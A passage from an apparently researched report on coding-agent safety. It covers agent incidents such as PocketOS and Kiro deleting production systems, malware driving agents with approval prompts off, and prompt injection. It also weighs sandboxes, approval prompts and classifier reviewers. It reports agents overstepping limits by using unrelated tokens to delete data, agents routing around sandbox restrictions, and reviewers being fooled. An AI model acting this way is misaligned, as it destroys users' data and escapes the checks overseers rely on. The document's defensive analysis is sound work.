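2. It looked for an API token and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created this token to add and remove web domains, without knowing that it also allowed every other operation.
3. The agent sent a single request with `curl`, and Railway deleted the volume that held the production database. Railway stored the volume's backups on the same volume, so they disappeared too.

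The deletion took nine seconds, and the newest backup PocketOS could restore was three months old. The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars from rental companies that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping rebuild those records from payment histories, calendars and emails.

Mahmoud Abdelwahab, writing for Railway, reports that the company later recovered the database in full. Crane's post predates the recovery, so anyone who reads only that post will overestimate the damage.

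Crane also published the agent's "confession", in which it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. This is weak evidence of the cause, because the model wrote it after the event. The request is much better documented, since Crane and Abdelwahab both print it. Crane's project had rules against destructive actions, but they were instructions in a prompt, and nothing enforced them.

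A local sandbox might have prevented the deletion, though not reliably. The default policies of Codex and Claude Code let commands read most files, so the agent could probably have found the token. A virtual machine would have hidden the token only if it was stored outside the mounted folders, and Crane doesn't say where it was. Blocking Railway's API would have stopped the request. But the agent was working on a staging environment that seems to have run on Railway too, so the developer might well have allowed access to the API, which would have let through requests about production as well.

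A token that could manage only domains would have been more dependable, because Railway would have rejected the deletion wherever the request came from. Crane complains that Railway offered no such tokens. If so, the remaining option was to keep the token off the developer's computer.

Railway changed its own service instead. It announced in *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) that deletions through its API now take effect only after 48 hours, the same delay its web dashboard already had. This protects customers from faulty scripts and employees' mistakes as well as from agents, and it requires no isolation on anyone's laptop.

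According to Docker's summary of a *Financial Times* report, Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, had much broader access in December 2025 because it was running with an engineer's operator-level permissions. The engineer asked it to fix a small bug in Cost Explorer, the tool that shows AWS customers their spending. Kiro deleted the production environment to rebuild it, and Cost Explorer was down for 13 hours in one of AWS's regions in mainland China.

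Amazon disputes that AI was to blame. It attributed the outage to a misconfigured role (a set of permissions) and said any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. Secondary accounts differ on the safeguards. Docker reports that AI-initiated changes to production didn't need a second person's approval, while Adversa AI reports that Kiro's inherited permissions bypassed a two-person check. In both accounts, the permissions let one actor delete the environment alone. Amazon later made peer review mandatory for production access.

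A sandbox on the engineer's computer would hardly have helped here. Kiro's task was to repair a service on AWS, so it had to connect and log in to AWS. A credential proxy would have kept the login details out of the sandbox but still added them to the deletion request. A separate kernel would have protected the engineer's computer, which was not at risk. Amazon needed a role that could fix the bug but not delete production, or a second person to approve the deletion.

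Isolation can protect a production database when the task doesn't need access to it. The AI Incident Database also lists a July 2026 report that GPT-5.6 deleted the software engineer Bruno Lemos's production database during local testing. Local tests can normally use a test database. Blocking network access to the production server or keeping its password off the computer would have protected the data.

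At the other extreme, some system administration requires giving the agent control of the machine it might damage. In *Told to reboot a server, it destroyed systemd, destroyed containers*, lasertiger claims losses of more than $10,000 from a Codex session. A sandbox strict enough to protect systemd, the program that starts and manages services on most Linux systems, would probably also have blocked the reboot that the user wanted. Giving the agent a script that can only reboot the server would be safer.

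### Theft of secrets

On August 26, 2025, attackers published malicious versions of Nx, a popular build tool, to the npm registry. According to Docker, an installation script searched for cryptocurrency wallets, GitHub and npm tokens, environment variables and SSH keys, then uploaded what it found to public repositories it created in the victims' GitHub accounts. GitHub disabled these repositories eight hours later. By then, the security company Wiz had identified more than a thousand valid GitHub tokens, dozens of valid cloud and npm credentials, and about 20,000 other files.

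The malware also used the victims' coding agents. If it found Claude Code, Gemini CLI or Amazon Q, it started the agent with a flag that turned off approval prompts and instructed it to search for sensitive files. A developer's habit of reading every prompt carefully therefore gave no protection. Running the installation in an operating-system sandbox would have helped more, because any agent the script started would have inherited the sandbox's limits.

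Those limits would have had to be stricter than the usual defaults. Blocking reads of the home directory would have protected the SSH keys and wallets stored there. A network allowlist with only the npm registry would have stopped the upload to GitHub. But many developers also allow GitHub, and the upload would have gone through, much as files left Claude Cowork through an approved address. A credential proxy would have kept the malware from stealing the GitHub token, but if the token could create repositories, the malware could still have used it to publish other files.

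Docker claims that in many cases an agent, not the developer, had installed Nx, but gives no number. This matters because a sandbox around the agent can't protect a developer who runs `npm install` in an ordinary terminal.

The theft in Anthropic's February 2026 exercise needed only a prompt that an employee agreed to run, and no malware. The 24 successes in 25 runs measure how reliably that prompt worked after it had succeeded once. They don't show how often employees would fall for such an email, or how Claude would respond to a different prompt.

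Anthropic's engineers point out that a human contractor given the same script would have done the same. Besides the file and network limits they recommend, keeping long-lived credentials off the computer would have stopped the theft. After the exercise, the team shared the working prompt on Slack before someone noticed that some of the company's agents read Slack. They added a canary string, a unique piece of text, so they could tell whether an agent had picked up the prompt.

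Some attacks needed no prompt. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three flaws in Claude Code that let a project affect the computer before the user had agreed to trust its folder. In the simplest case, a developer clones a repository to review a pull request, and the repository contains a `.claude/settings.json` file with a hook that runs the attacker's command. Claude Code read this file at startup and ran the command before asking whether the user trusted the folder.

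Anthropic fixed the flaws by making Claude Code wait for the user's answer before it processes a project's settings. Its engineers advise other developers to treat opening a project like a request from the internet. Hooks run outside Claude Code's command sandbox, so only a boundary around the whole agent would have limited the attacker. The fix depends on the user's judgement, since someone who trusts a folder without checking its settings could presumably still run a malicious hook.

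### Which controls would have worked

In the table, a container or virtual machine counts as a file limit when it helps by leaving files out of the agent's environment. "Separate kernel" refers only to the added protection against kernel flaws.

| Case | File limits | Network limits | Separate kernel | Withheld or narrower credentials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code deletes a home directory, December 2025 | Yes, except perhaps for the project | No | No | No |
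| Codex deletes Shumer's files, July 2026 | Yes | No | No | No |
| Claude deletes Guillemot's data, August 2026 | Yes, if the test could write only to temporary files | No | No | No |
| PocketOS database, April 2026 | Only if they hid the token | Only if they blocked Railway's API | No | Yes |
| Kiro and Cost Explorer, December 2025 | No | No, because the task needed AWS | No | Yes, with a role that could not delete production |
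| Nx packages, August 2025 | Yes, for secrets in blocked folders | Yes, if they blocked GitHub | No | Yes, for secrets kept off the computer |
| Anthropic's exercise, February 2026 | Yes, if they blocked `~/.aws` | Yes, if they blocked the outside address | No | Yes |
| Claude Code's pre-trust flaws, 2025–2026 | Partly, if they covered the whole agent | Partly, if they covered the whole agent | No | Partly, by leaving less to steal |

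None of these cases involved a kernel exploit. The agents and attackers used ordinary commands, stored logins and approved connections. A separate kernel can still help against skilled attackers, who may exploit kernel flaws. But for a developer worried about accidents like these, limiting file access and removing powerful tokens should come first.

### What case reports cannot show

Docker counts at least ten public incidents across six coding tools between October 2024 and February 2026. This doesn't give a failure rate, because nobody has a matching count of sessions without incidents. Sottiaux said the GPT-5.6 deletions happen "extremely rarely", but gave no figures. Counting entries in the AI Incident Database wouldn't give a rate either, because the database groups similar cases under the first report.

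The reports are also a biased sample. Few people would post about the error message from a sandbox that blocked a deletion, while Shumer's loss drew millions of views. And if most sessions run without a sandbox, most accidents will happen in those sessions even if sandboxes prevent none. So the reports show that accidents that file limits would prevent do happen, but the case for those limits rests mainly on how the kernel enforces them.

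Thefts are probably underreported compared with deletions. Users are likely to notice an empty home directory, but Anthropic's engineers warn that after a successful prompt injection, the log may show only an authorised API call. Strong isolation can make investigation harder. Companies evaluating Claude Cowork found that their endpoint detection software, which checks employees' computers for signs of attack, couldn't monitor activity inside its virtual machine. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, but acknowledges that this isn't live monitoring.

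Two widely reported episodes provide little evidence about ordinary development because they happened during cybersecurity evaluations, not on developers' laptops. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents left their test environments. In Anthropic's tests that year, a misconfiguration exposed real outside systems to Claude.

In *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, one poster reports that everything in a friend's Documents folder disappeared on September 22, 2026, the day the friend first used Codex on a Mac. The sandbox and approval prompts were on, and the session log contained no command that deleted the folder's contents. The Trash had changed five seconds before Codex started its first conversation. The poster suspects the app itself, which the sandbox wouldn't have restricted because it applies only to Codex's commands. But another program or a person could also have emptied the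 folder, and the log can't rule that out because it records only the agent's commands.

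## Usage data: approval prompts, automatic review and sandboxes

Case reports cover sessions that went wrong, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Cursor have also published some figures on ordinary use of their coding agents. Most of these figures measure how often an agent stops and how often people let it continue, and few measure harm.

### What a 93% approval rate means

In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reported 97%. Neither post states how many users or prompts it covers, so the rise may only reflect a different mix of commands.

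An approval rate doesn't measure how often developers make mistakes. Suppose two developers each see 100 prompts, two of them for harmful commands, and each approves 93%. A careful developer might reject both harmful commands and five harmless ones that seemed pointless, while a careless one might reject seven harmless commands and approve both harmful ones.

Anthropic accepts that most prompts are probably for safe commands, but still sees the 97% approval rate as a sign of reflexive clicking. It contrasts this with the plans Claude proposes, 39% of which users reject. The comparison is weak, since people can reject a plan simply because they want a different design.

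In a more informative experiment from the same post, a research vendor gave 1,053 paid professional testers a coding task without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through, it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session, but only about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. This is approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention to each prompt as they see more of them. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so developers at their own computers may well refuse such commands more often.

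Survey responses also suggest that many developers don't closely review the actions they approve. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. Even among those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, the share was 61%.

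The approval rate also leaves out the prompts that users have turned off. Anthropic reports that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. It counts 5% who allowed any command and another 43% who allowed an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because an interpreter can run any code. A quarter of interactive sessions started in the mode that skips prompts. Some of those may have run in containers or virtual machines, but Anthropic doesn't report how many.

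Prompts can fail even when someone reads them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these 105 reports, actions had run without a prompt. In 31, the prompt gave the user too little information, for example by showing a script's name but not what the script would do.

### Experienced users interrupt more

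In a study published in February 2026, Anthropic also found that experienced users auto-approve more often than new ones. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users let Claude Code run with full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with roughly 750 sessions of experience. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users.

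Anthropic's explanation is that new users check each step, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when it goes wrong. This is plausible, but the figures don't show that interruptions prevent harm. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. Watching the agent works well for catching a misguided redesign that takes ten minutes, but much less well for stopping a deletion like the one at PocketOS, which took nine seconds.

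Wu and colleagues found no sign that developers who gave agents more autonomy compensated for it. These developers tended to approve more actions without close review and were no more likely to use other safeguards.

### Can a sandbox be both safer and faster?

If too many approval prompts make people careless, asking less often could improve both security and speed. Anthropic made this argument when it introduced Claude Code's sandbox in 2025. Sandboxed commands can run without a prompt because the kernel limits what they can reach, and the user only has to decide when a command needs something outside those limits. The agent is then interrupted less often, and the user can give more attention to the remaining prompts.

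Anthropic reported that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84% in its internal usage. The company later repeated the figure in a post on containment without mentioning that it came from internal use. Anthropic's staff probably know the sandbox better than most users and may have set up their projects to suit it.

An 84% cut would reduce the 100 prompts in the example to 16. That measures convenience, and the effect on safety depends on what the two harmful commands do. If one deletes the home directory, the sandbox blocks it no matter how tired the developer is. If the other deletes uncommitted work inside the project, it now runs without a prompt, so the developer no longer has a chance to refuse it.

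The experiment with paid testers gives only modest support to the hope that people will read the remaining prompts more carefully. Even early in a session, when the testers had seen few prompts, they approved about 83% of the dangerous commands.

Cursor reports a smaller reduction. Betts, Gaitonde and Haugland, in *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents*, found that sandboxed agents stopped 40% less often than unsandboxed ones. About a third of requests on supported platforms ran in the sandbox. The two companies' figures aren't directly comparable, because Cursor counts stops among its own users and doesn't say whether the sandboxed and unsandboxed groups did similar work. Still, Cursor's result is a reason not to expect an 84% reduction everywhere.

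A sandbox removes more approval prompts when more of the work stays inside its boundary. A developer refactoring a library with local tests may see almost no prompts. Someone working on the web application described earlier, with private packages, Docker Compose and pushes to GitHub, could run into the boundary at every stage. At Cursor, the most common reason sandboxed agents had to ask for approval was that they needed internet access.

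Prompt counts also leave out the time an agent wastes on failed commands. Cursor's agents at first kept retrying blocked commands without asking for more access. They recovered much better once the harness showed them which restriction had caused the failure. In *Allow list disappears unless you choose sandbox*, Cursor user JenC wanted to bypass the sandbox because "so many things fail there", and often saw the agent write Python scripts to edit files because the sandbox restricted it.

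By March 2026, Anthropic was describing sandboxing as "safe but high-maintenance", because each new capability needs configuring and anything that requires network or host access breaks the isolation. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes how users at OpenAI and elsewhere respond to this friction. Some switch Codex to full access, and others write very broad exceptions. For example, a "sizable minority" of OpenAI's internal users allowed every command that began with `python` to run outside the sandbox. One configuration file always allowed a command that starts a second copy of Codex with its protections off.

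Sandboxing improves both security and speed when an agent's work stays mostly inside the sandbox, but if the work often needs access outside it, the friction can leave a developer with less protection than a looser sandbox would have given.

### Replacing the click with a classifier

Automatic review also reduces prompts, whether the agent runs in a sandbox or on the host. In Claude Code's auto mode, the agent can read files and edit project files without review. A language model classifier reviews most other actions, including shell commands and web requests. Its first stage gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If that stage flags an action, a second stage reasons about the same material and makes the final decision.

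The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they can't bias the classifier toward approval. It also removes tool output, where an attacker's instructions would usually arrive. A separate detector scans that output and warns the agent about suspected prompt injections.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and looks for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code asks the user to decide instead. Auto mode ignores permission rules that would let arbitrary code run, such as one that allows all Python commands.

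This gives the classifier an advantage over a person who sees only `npm test`. If Claude has just written something harmful into a test file, the classifier receives that edit as one of the tool calls. But it doesn't receive the code inside a downloaded package, and the default rules let Claude install packages that the project already lists. A malicious dependency could therefore get past automatic review, which is a good reason to install packages in a sandbox.

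#### Anthropic's error rates

Anthropic published three tests of the classifier in March 2026:

- On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees, it wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones.
- On 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data to an outside destination, it missed 5.7%.
- On 52 real "overeager" actions, in which Claude had gone beyond what the user authorised, it missed 17%.

The first stage alone would have missed only 6.6% of the overeager actions but blocked 8.5% of the harmless calls. Anthropic accepted more misses to reduce interruptions.

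Anthropic later said that auto mode catches about 83% of overeager actions, which appears to restate the 17% miss rate. That rate comes from only 52 cases, and nine misses out of 52 would give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 30%. Anthropic also tuned the first stage on these cases, so the classifier might do worse on new ones.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classed it as something the user had agreed to. For example, it might treat "clean up the PR" as permission for a force-push, which can overwrite a branch's history.

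Fifty sessions like the one in the example would contain 100 harmful commands and 4,900 harmless ones. At Anthropic's rates, the classifier would let 17 harmful commands run and wrongly block about 20 harmless ones. People as inattentive as the paid testers would let about 86 harmful commands run. A developer who reads each prompt carefully might do better than both, and Anthropic acknowledges that such a person could lose protection by switching to auto mode.

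#### Later comparisons

Anthropic gave the classifier the same dangerous commands it gave the paid testers, and the classifier blocked 89% of them. Willison accepts that this is better than constant prompting, but points out that the other 11% still get through.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model classified 6.3% of the manual-approval sessions as containing serious harm the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of the auto-mode sessions. These are among the few figures on actual harm, but they don't measure the risk of an ordinary session, because they cover only flagged sessions from accounts that share their data. Users also chose their own modes and may have kept manual approval for riskier work.

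Anthropic commissioned the testing company Trajectory Labs to run 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each. No attack succeeded against the three Claude models tested in auto mode. Against GPT-5.6 Sol, 5.83% succeeded with Codex's automatic review and 19.03% in full-access mode. But only 0.09% succeeded against Claude models with no approval prompts or classifier, so the Claude results mostly reflect the models' own resistance and show very little about what the classifier adds.

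#### When the request leaves the limits unstated

Independent researchers have found much higher miss rates on vague requests. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested the agents Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code on 128 operations tasks, such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files. The tasks came from *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), an earlier stress test of auto mode. The requests were deliberately ambiguous; one asked the agent to delete old experiment files without saying to delete only the user's own.

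The automatic reviewers approved 54% of out-of-scope actions in Claude Code, 80% in Qwen Code and 93% in Codex. Yang and colleagues then resubmitted the same actions, first with the original request and then with a sentence stating the limits:

| Reviewer | Misses, original request | Misses, limits stated | False alarms, original request | False alarms, limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
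| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Claude Code's miss rate rose from 54% to 67% on identical actions because its decisions vary between runs. There were only 24 out-of-scope actions, so a few changed decisions were enough to shift the rate this much.

These results are compatible with Anthropic's because they measure something different. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions across the three products, 132 broke a rule that appeared in neither the request nor the tool output. A user might well have known that a colleague's files were off limits, so human review has an advantage here if the user notices whose files the command would delete.

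The easiest remedy is to state the limits at the start. When Yang and colleagues reran all the tasks that way, none of the three agents proposed an out-of-scope action in 384 runs. But the researchers took the added sentences from the benchmark's answer key, and real users will sometimes forget to state a limit.

### Using a sandbox and a reviewer together

Codex's Auto-review, which OpenAI released in April 2026, comes into play only when a command needs to leave the sandbox. OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that the sandbox's file and network limits stay the same, and only the reviewer changes. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from internal use:

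1. The sandbox handled 9,280 actions without any approval.
2. The other 720 needed to cross the boundary, and Auto-review approved 713 of them.
3. It denied seven. Codex found a safer alternative for four and stopped to ask the user about three.

With manual approval, all 720 requests would have interrupted the user, or about one action in 14, so a lot of friction can remain even when a sandbox handles 93% of actions. Auto-review cut the interruptions to three, which OpenAI rounds to "roughly 200x" fewer. It also approved 99% of the requests, a higher rate than that of Claude Code's users. Since a classifier doesn't get tired, a high approval rate can't prove fatigue by itself.

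In OpenAI's tests, Auto-review caught 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions. It caught 99.3% of prompt injection cases involving remote code, stolen secrets or uploads, but the rate fell to 90.2% when the test also included destructive deletions and data tampering. OpenAI says many of the extra misses weren't serious. Its red-teamers also found ways to mislead Auto-review, which never checks what happens inside the sandbox.

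Automatic review weakens the case for sandboxing as the more convenient option. Vorwerck (2026) reports in *Running auto mode in production* that, across all Claude Code use, Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the old default of manual approval. Sandboxing's 84% cut in prompts, measured only inside Anthropic, is roughly a sixfold reduction. The measures differ, but auto mode seems to reduce interruptions at least as much and needs far less configuration. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) lists auto mode as the built-in default on every plan since version 2.1.283, so most new users will never see the stream of prompts that the sandbox was meant to reduce.

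The remaining reason to add a sandbox is that its protection doesn't depend on a model's judgement. In Anthropic's phishing exercise, a classifier that checks whether the user consented would have found that they had. Anthropic has since designed auto mode never to approve sending secrets outside, even on request, but the classifier still has to detect the attempt. A sandbox that blocks the connection stops the attempt even if the classifier misses it.

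Some developers still approve calls manually for a small part of their work. Chad Kunsman, a cloud engineer at the payroll company Gusto, told Vorwerck that auto mode was a better choice than skipping permissions, but he turns it off and checks each call by hand when a session touches production infrastructure.

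## Survey evidence and adoption: who uses a sandbox and why others do not

The usage figures from Anthropic, OpenAI and Cursor count prompts, sessions and requests, so they don't show how many developers use a sandbox or why others don't. The most direct evidence comes from a small survey reported in *SideKernel*. Dimitrios Prasakis of the Georgia Institute of Technology was planning a sandbox for Macs and wanted to know what discouraged people from using the existing ones.

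### A survey of 68 agent users

Prasakis's survey had 80 respondents, 68 of whom used AI coding agents. Of those 68, 26 (38.2%) currently used an isolation environment for their agents, 7 (10.3%) had used one but stopped, and 35 (51.5%) had never used one.

Most current sandbox users had made an extra effort to get one. Twelve used Docker Sandboxes, nine used a full virtual machine, seven used nono (an open-source tool built on Seatbelt and Landlock), and two kept a separate computer for AI work. Some used more than one.

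The 33 current and former users could select several difficulties from a list:

| Difficulty | People, out of 33 |
|---|---|
| Setting everything up from scratch, including the shell, tools and logins | 8 |
| Getting ports, localhost or networking to work | 8 |
| Sharing files between the sandbox and the host | 7 |
| Managing several sandboxes | 5 |
| Initial installation or setup | 5 |
| Slowness | 4 |
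| Crashes | 3 |
| A mismatch of operating systems, such as a Linux-only sandbox on a Mac | 3 |
| Usual host tools not working inside | 2 |

No single problem affected more than a quarter of them. Nine of the 26 current users reported no significant difficulties, an answer that former users couldn't choose. Six of the seven former users said the security benefit wasn't worth the effort, an option offered only to them. Respondents said an ideal sandbox would be "nearly invisible" and let them save a working setup as a template.

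The 35 people who had never used a sandbox could also give several reasons:

| Reason | People, out of 35 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Had never considered it | 21 | 60.0% |
| Didn't know of any good options | 11 | 31.4% |
| Thought the benefit not worth the effort for their use | 9 | 25.7% |
| Considered their agent's built-in sandbox sufficient | 7 | 20.0% |
| Had looked into it and found it too difficult | 4 | 11.4% |

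Only four of the 35 had looked into sandboxes and given up because they seemed too difficult. An easier sandbox might have kept some of the former users, but it wouldn't by itself reach the 21 people who had never considered using one.

### Who answered, and what counted as a sandbox

Prasakis recruited people through a personal professional network, a startup community in Zurich, and Georgia Tech's course forum and Slack channels. A third of the agent users worked in cybersecurity, and only a fifth described themselves as software developers or engineers. Prasakis therefore expects real adoption to be well below 38.2% and treats the results as informal signals. Even if the 68 people had been a random sample, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 28% to 50%. The list of answers may also have influenced the results, because Prasakis wrote it while planning a competing product.

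"Never used one" doesn't always mean unrestricted host execution, since seven people who gave that answer considered their agent's built-in sandbox sufficient. If all seven had that sandbox running, 33 of the 68 agent users (49%) would have had some isolation. But 59 of the 68 used Claude Code, whose sandbox is off by default, so some of the seven may never have turned it on.

Respondents could also have been using a sandbox without knowing it. Twenty-six used Codex, which normally runs commands in a sandbox by default, so some of them could have said they had never considered a sandbox while using one every day. The survey is therefore better evidence about who deliberately sets up isolation than about whose commands run without limits. Prasakis is probably right that fewer than 38% of developers in general install a separate sandbox, but the share with some enforced limit could be higher.

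### Larger studies of safeguards and settings

In the larger survey by Wu and colleagues, 63% of the 203 respondents required approval or warnings before risky actions, 53% restricted the agent's access, and 20% logged or audited its actions. "Restricting access" could also mean a permission rule that the harness checks, so the 53% isn't a rate of sandbox use.

A lack of concern doesn't seem to explain why people go without safeguards. In the same survey, 64% of respondents were very or extremely concerned about agents having excessive permissions, and 62% about unsafe commands. Wu and colleagues tested 80 pairings of a concern with a safeguard and found no significant association in any. A sample of this size could miss a weak association, but a strong one should have appeared.

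Settings files show what people have allowed more reliably than surveys do. UpGuard (2026), a security company, collected 18,470 of the files in which Claude Code stores a user's permissions for one project, all from public GitHub repositories. Of these files, 22.2% allowed every `rm` command, which deletes files, 14.5% allowed every Python script, and 19.7% allowed Claude to push to a remote repository without asking. Only 1.1% contained a rule that denied anything.

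These figures don't show how many of the projects ran in a container, where a broad `rm` rule is much less dangerous. The sample is also unusual, since developers normally keep these files out of their repositories.

UpGuard probably overstates one of the risks. It found that 29% of the files allowed every `find` command, and warned that `find` can run any other program through its `-exec` option. Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues (2026), in *Scanning the Harness*, at first also assumed that a general rule for `find` covers `-exec`. They then learned from Claude Code's documentation that such a rule doesn't approve `-exec` or `-delete`, and removed 62 findings. They checked the documentation in September 2026, so the exception may not have existed when UpGuard collected its files.

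Kapner and colleagues examined 2,660 agent setups in public repositories. In 67 of them, the agent had permission to run any shell command or broad access to programs, such as Python, that can run arbitrary code. That is 2.5% of all the setups, or 12.6% of those with settings or hook files. The setups came largely from projects that advertise or distribute agent tools, whose owners may be more careful with files they expect others to copy. UpGuard's files are more likely to have built up as users chose "always allow" during their own work.

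Anthropic's figure for June 2026 was much higher, at about 48% of active command-line users. It counts people, so one loose rule is enough to include someone with ten projects. None of these studies measured sandbox use, so they can't be used to check Prasakis's 38.2%.

### How defaults shape adoption

On a Mac, Codex runs in a sandbox by default. Claude Code users have to run the `/sandbox` command and choose a mode, and on Linux they must first install extra packages. Docker Sandboxes is a separate product that developers have to install and then use to start the agent. Someone who has never considered a sandbox will take none of these steps, so of the three, only Codex's default protects them.

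Agents differ widely in the safety controls they include by default. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) compared the source code of eleven harnesses. Codex is its example of the most extensive controls, with command rules, a model that reviews approvals and an operating-system sandbox on three platforms. Mini-SWE-Agent, a small research tool, is at the other end and limits only cost and the number of steps. The paper describes OpenCode as the dedicated coding agent with the most stars on GitHub, and Rombaut found that it ran commands in the plain local shell. Developers who choose an agent for its popularity or price therefore also choose its level of isolation, probably without comparing it with that of other agents.

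Users can still turn off a sandbox that is on by default. The Codex user who later lost 240 GB of files had turned on full access because the sandbox kept getting in the way. Full access is a single setting, so trouble with one command can lead a user to remove the protection from all of them. A default sandbox therefore works best when ordinary tasks rarely run into its limits and when making a small exception is as easy as turning it off.

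How much difference the default makes is unknown, because the available figures compare different products with different users.

Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code, which probably lowers sandbox use, since people who see few prompts have less reason to turn the sandbox on. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, if a repository's settings specify the mode that skips prompts, the session starts with manual approval instead. A cloned project therefore can't turn off the prompts, although it may still exempt some commands from the sandbox.

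### The case for running on the host

Developers who run agents on the host often want them to use the same tools and logins they use themselves. JenC, the Cursor user who wanted to bypass the sandbox, argued for this from experience. Anthropic's engineers partly agree, arguing that coding agents "have limited usefulness" without access to the user's files, shell and network.

But an agent that needs some of that access doesn't need all of it. An operating-system sandbox runs the developer's installed tools, and a credential proxy can log the agent in without exposing the password or token to it. Only two of the 33 people in Prasakis's survey said their usual tools didn't work inside the sandbox. Eight had trouble recreating their tools, settings and logins, but this setup often has to be done only once.

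An agent can be allowed to do more in a virtual machine than on the host. *Coding Agents in KVM* (Nagashima, 2026) describes a system that gives agents administrator rights inside a replaceable Ubuntu virtual machine. The agent can install a compiler or repair system packages without asking, which few developers would allow on their own computer. The argument for running on the host is strongest when the tools can't be moved off it, as with Xcode, or when the task is to administer the host itself.

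#### "Not worth the effort"

Nine of the people who had never used a sandbox agreed that "the security benefit does not seem worth the effort for my use case". That can be a reasonable judgement. Suppose a sandbox takes up ten minutes of a developer's time each week, or about eight hours over a working year. If the worst likely accident would destroy 40 hours of work, the sandbox must prevent at least one such accident every five years to save as much time as it takes. A hobbyist whose computer holds no valuable keys might well decide against using one.

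If the account can reach a company's source code or cloud services, the developer has the inconvenience of using the sandbox, but a stolen key mostly harms the employer and its customers. A sandbox may therefore be well worth the effort for the organisation even if it doesn't seem so to the developer.

The effort also depends on the type of isolation. Nagashima compares several options on Linux, and the simplest is a separate user account for the agent. The agent keeps the computer's normal tools, and ordinary file permissions can keep it out of the developer's home directory. It can still read any file that is open to every user, and file permissions don't limit its network access. A trusted person also has to make any changes to the system. But a separate account would have prevented several of the home directory deletions with very little setup.

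Nagashima's system automates most of the work of creating a virtual machine and installs Codex, Claude Code and several other agents. The user still has to choose settings and log in to services, and the virtual machine takes up memory and needs updates.

#### "I have backups and version control"

Most mistakes by coding agents are recoverable. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* searched 20,574 real sessions from 1,639 repositories for points where the developer objected to what the agent did. According to *Humans Are Missing from Coding Agent Research* (2026), 90.5% of these episodes required extra effort and reduced trust rather than causing irreversible damage. Someone who commits often and keeps good backups could reasonably decide that the remaining risk of losing files is small.

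Developers can't object to something they haven't noticed, so a stolen key might never appear in this kind of study. Backups don't help with theft, because restoring a disk doesn't make a copied key secret again. The developer has to revoke the key, and can only do so after discovering the theft.

Backups also work only if the agent can't reach them. PocketOS's agent deleted the newest backups along with the database. A bad command can also delete a local Git repository and its history, and Git doesn't normally store files elsewhere in the home directory.

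Developers who use sandboxes need backups too. Nagashima treats them as a separate requirement even with a virtual machine, because the agent can destroy anything in the project it is working on. The virtual machine protects everything outside the project, so the work itself needs a backup or a pushed commit.

#### "A leaky sandbox doesn't help"

There is good evidence that sandboxes can be escaped. *Top AI coding agents can be easy victims to sandbox escapes* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes attacks in which a program outside the sandbox reads something the agent has written inside it. An attacker can use Git hooks and editor settings in this way. A sandbox with a known escape may also give its user false confidence.

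Even so, a sandbox that a determined attacker can escape still stops a mistaken `rm -rf ~/`, because a model that writes such a command usually does nothing to get around the sandbox. The known leaks also suggest which parts are more likely to fail. Anthropic's engineers report that the hypervisor, gVisor and the system call filter have been dependable across the company's products, while the network proxy they wrote themselves failed. A developer worried about leaks should check the sandbox's exceptions and the files that host programs read later before giving up on it.

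#### Thoughtworks' recommendation

In April 2026, the technology consultancy Thoughtworks placed sandboxing for coding agents in the "Trial" ring of its Technology Radar, one step below "Adopt". Its *Sandboxed execution for coding agents* (2026) calls sandboxing "a sensible default rather than an optional enhancement", citing risks that range from accidental damage to exposed credentials.

This is expert opinion without measurements. But Thoughtworks also lists requirements for a productive sandbox that closely match the complaints in Prasakis's survey: everything needed to build and test the project, simple and secure logins, port forwarding, and enough processing power and memory. Thoughtworks leaves open whether a sandbox should reset after each run or keep its state. Resetting removes anything harmful the agent left behind, but it also removes the tools and logins that took time to set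 up, unless the developer has saved a template.

For individual developers, a sandbox that comes with the agent is a more sensible default than one they have to assemble. It takes little effort to try, and they can keep using it until they have a good reason not to on a particular project.

### What an organisation can enforce

A company can require sandboxes, but its software can enforce only some versions of that policy. According to Anthropic, Claude Code itself enforces only one form of isolation, the built-in command sandbox. Administrators can turn it on for everyone through managed settings, which reach employees' computers through device management software or from Anthropic's servers. They can also turn off auto mode.

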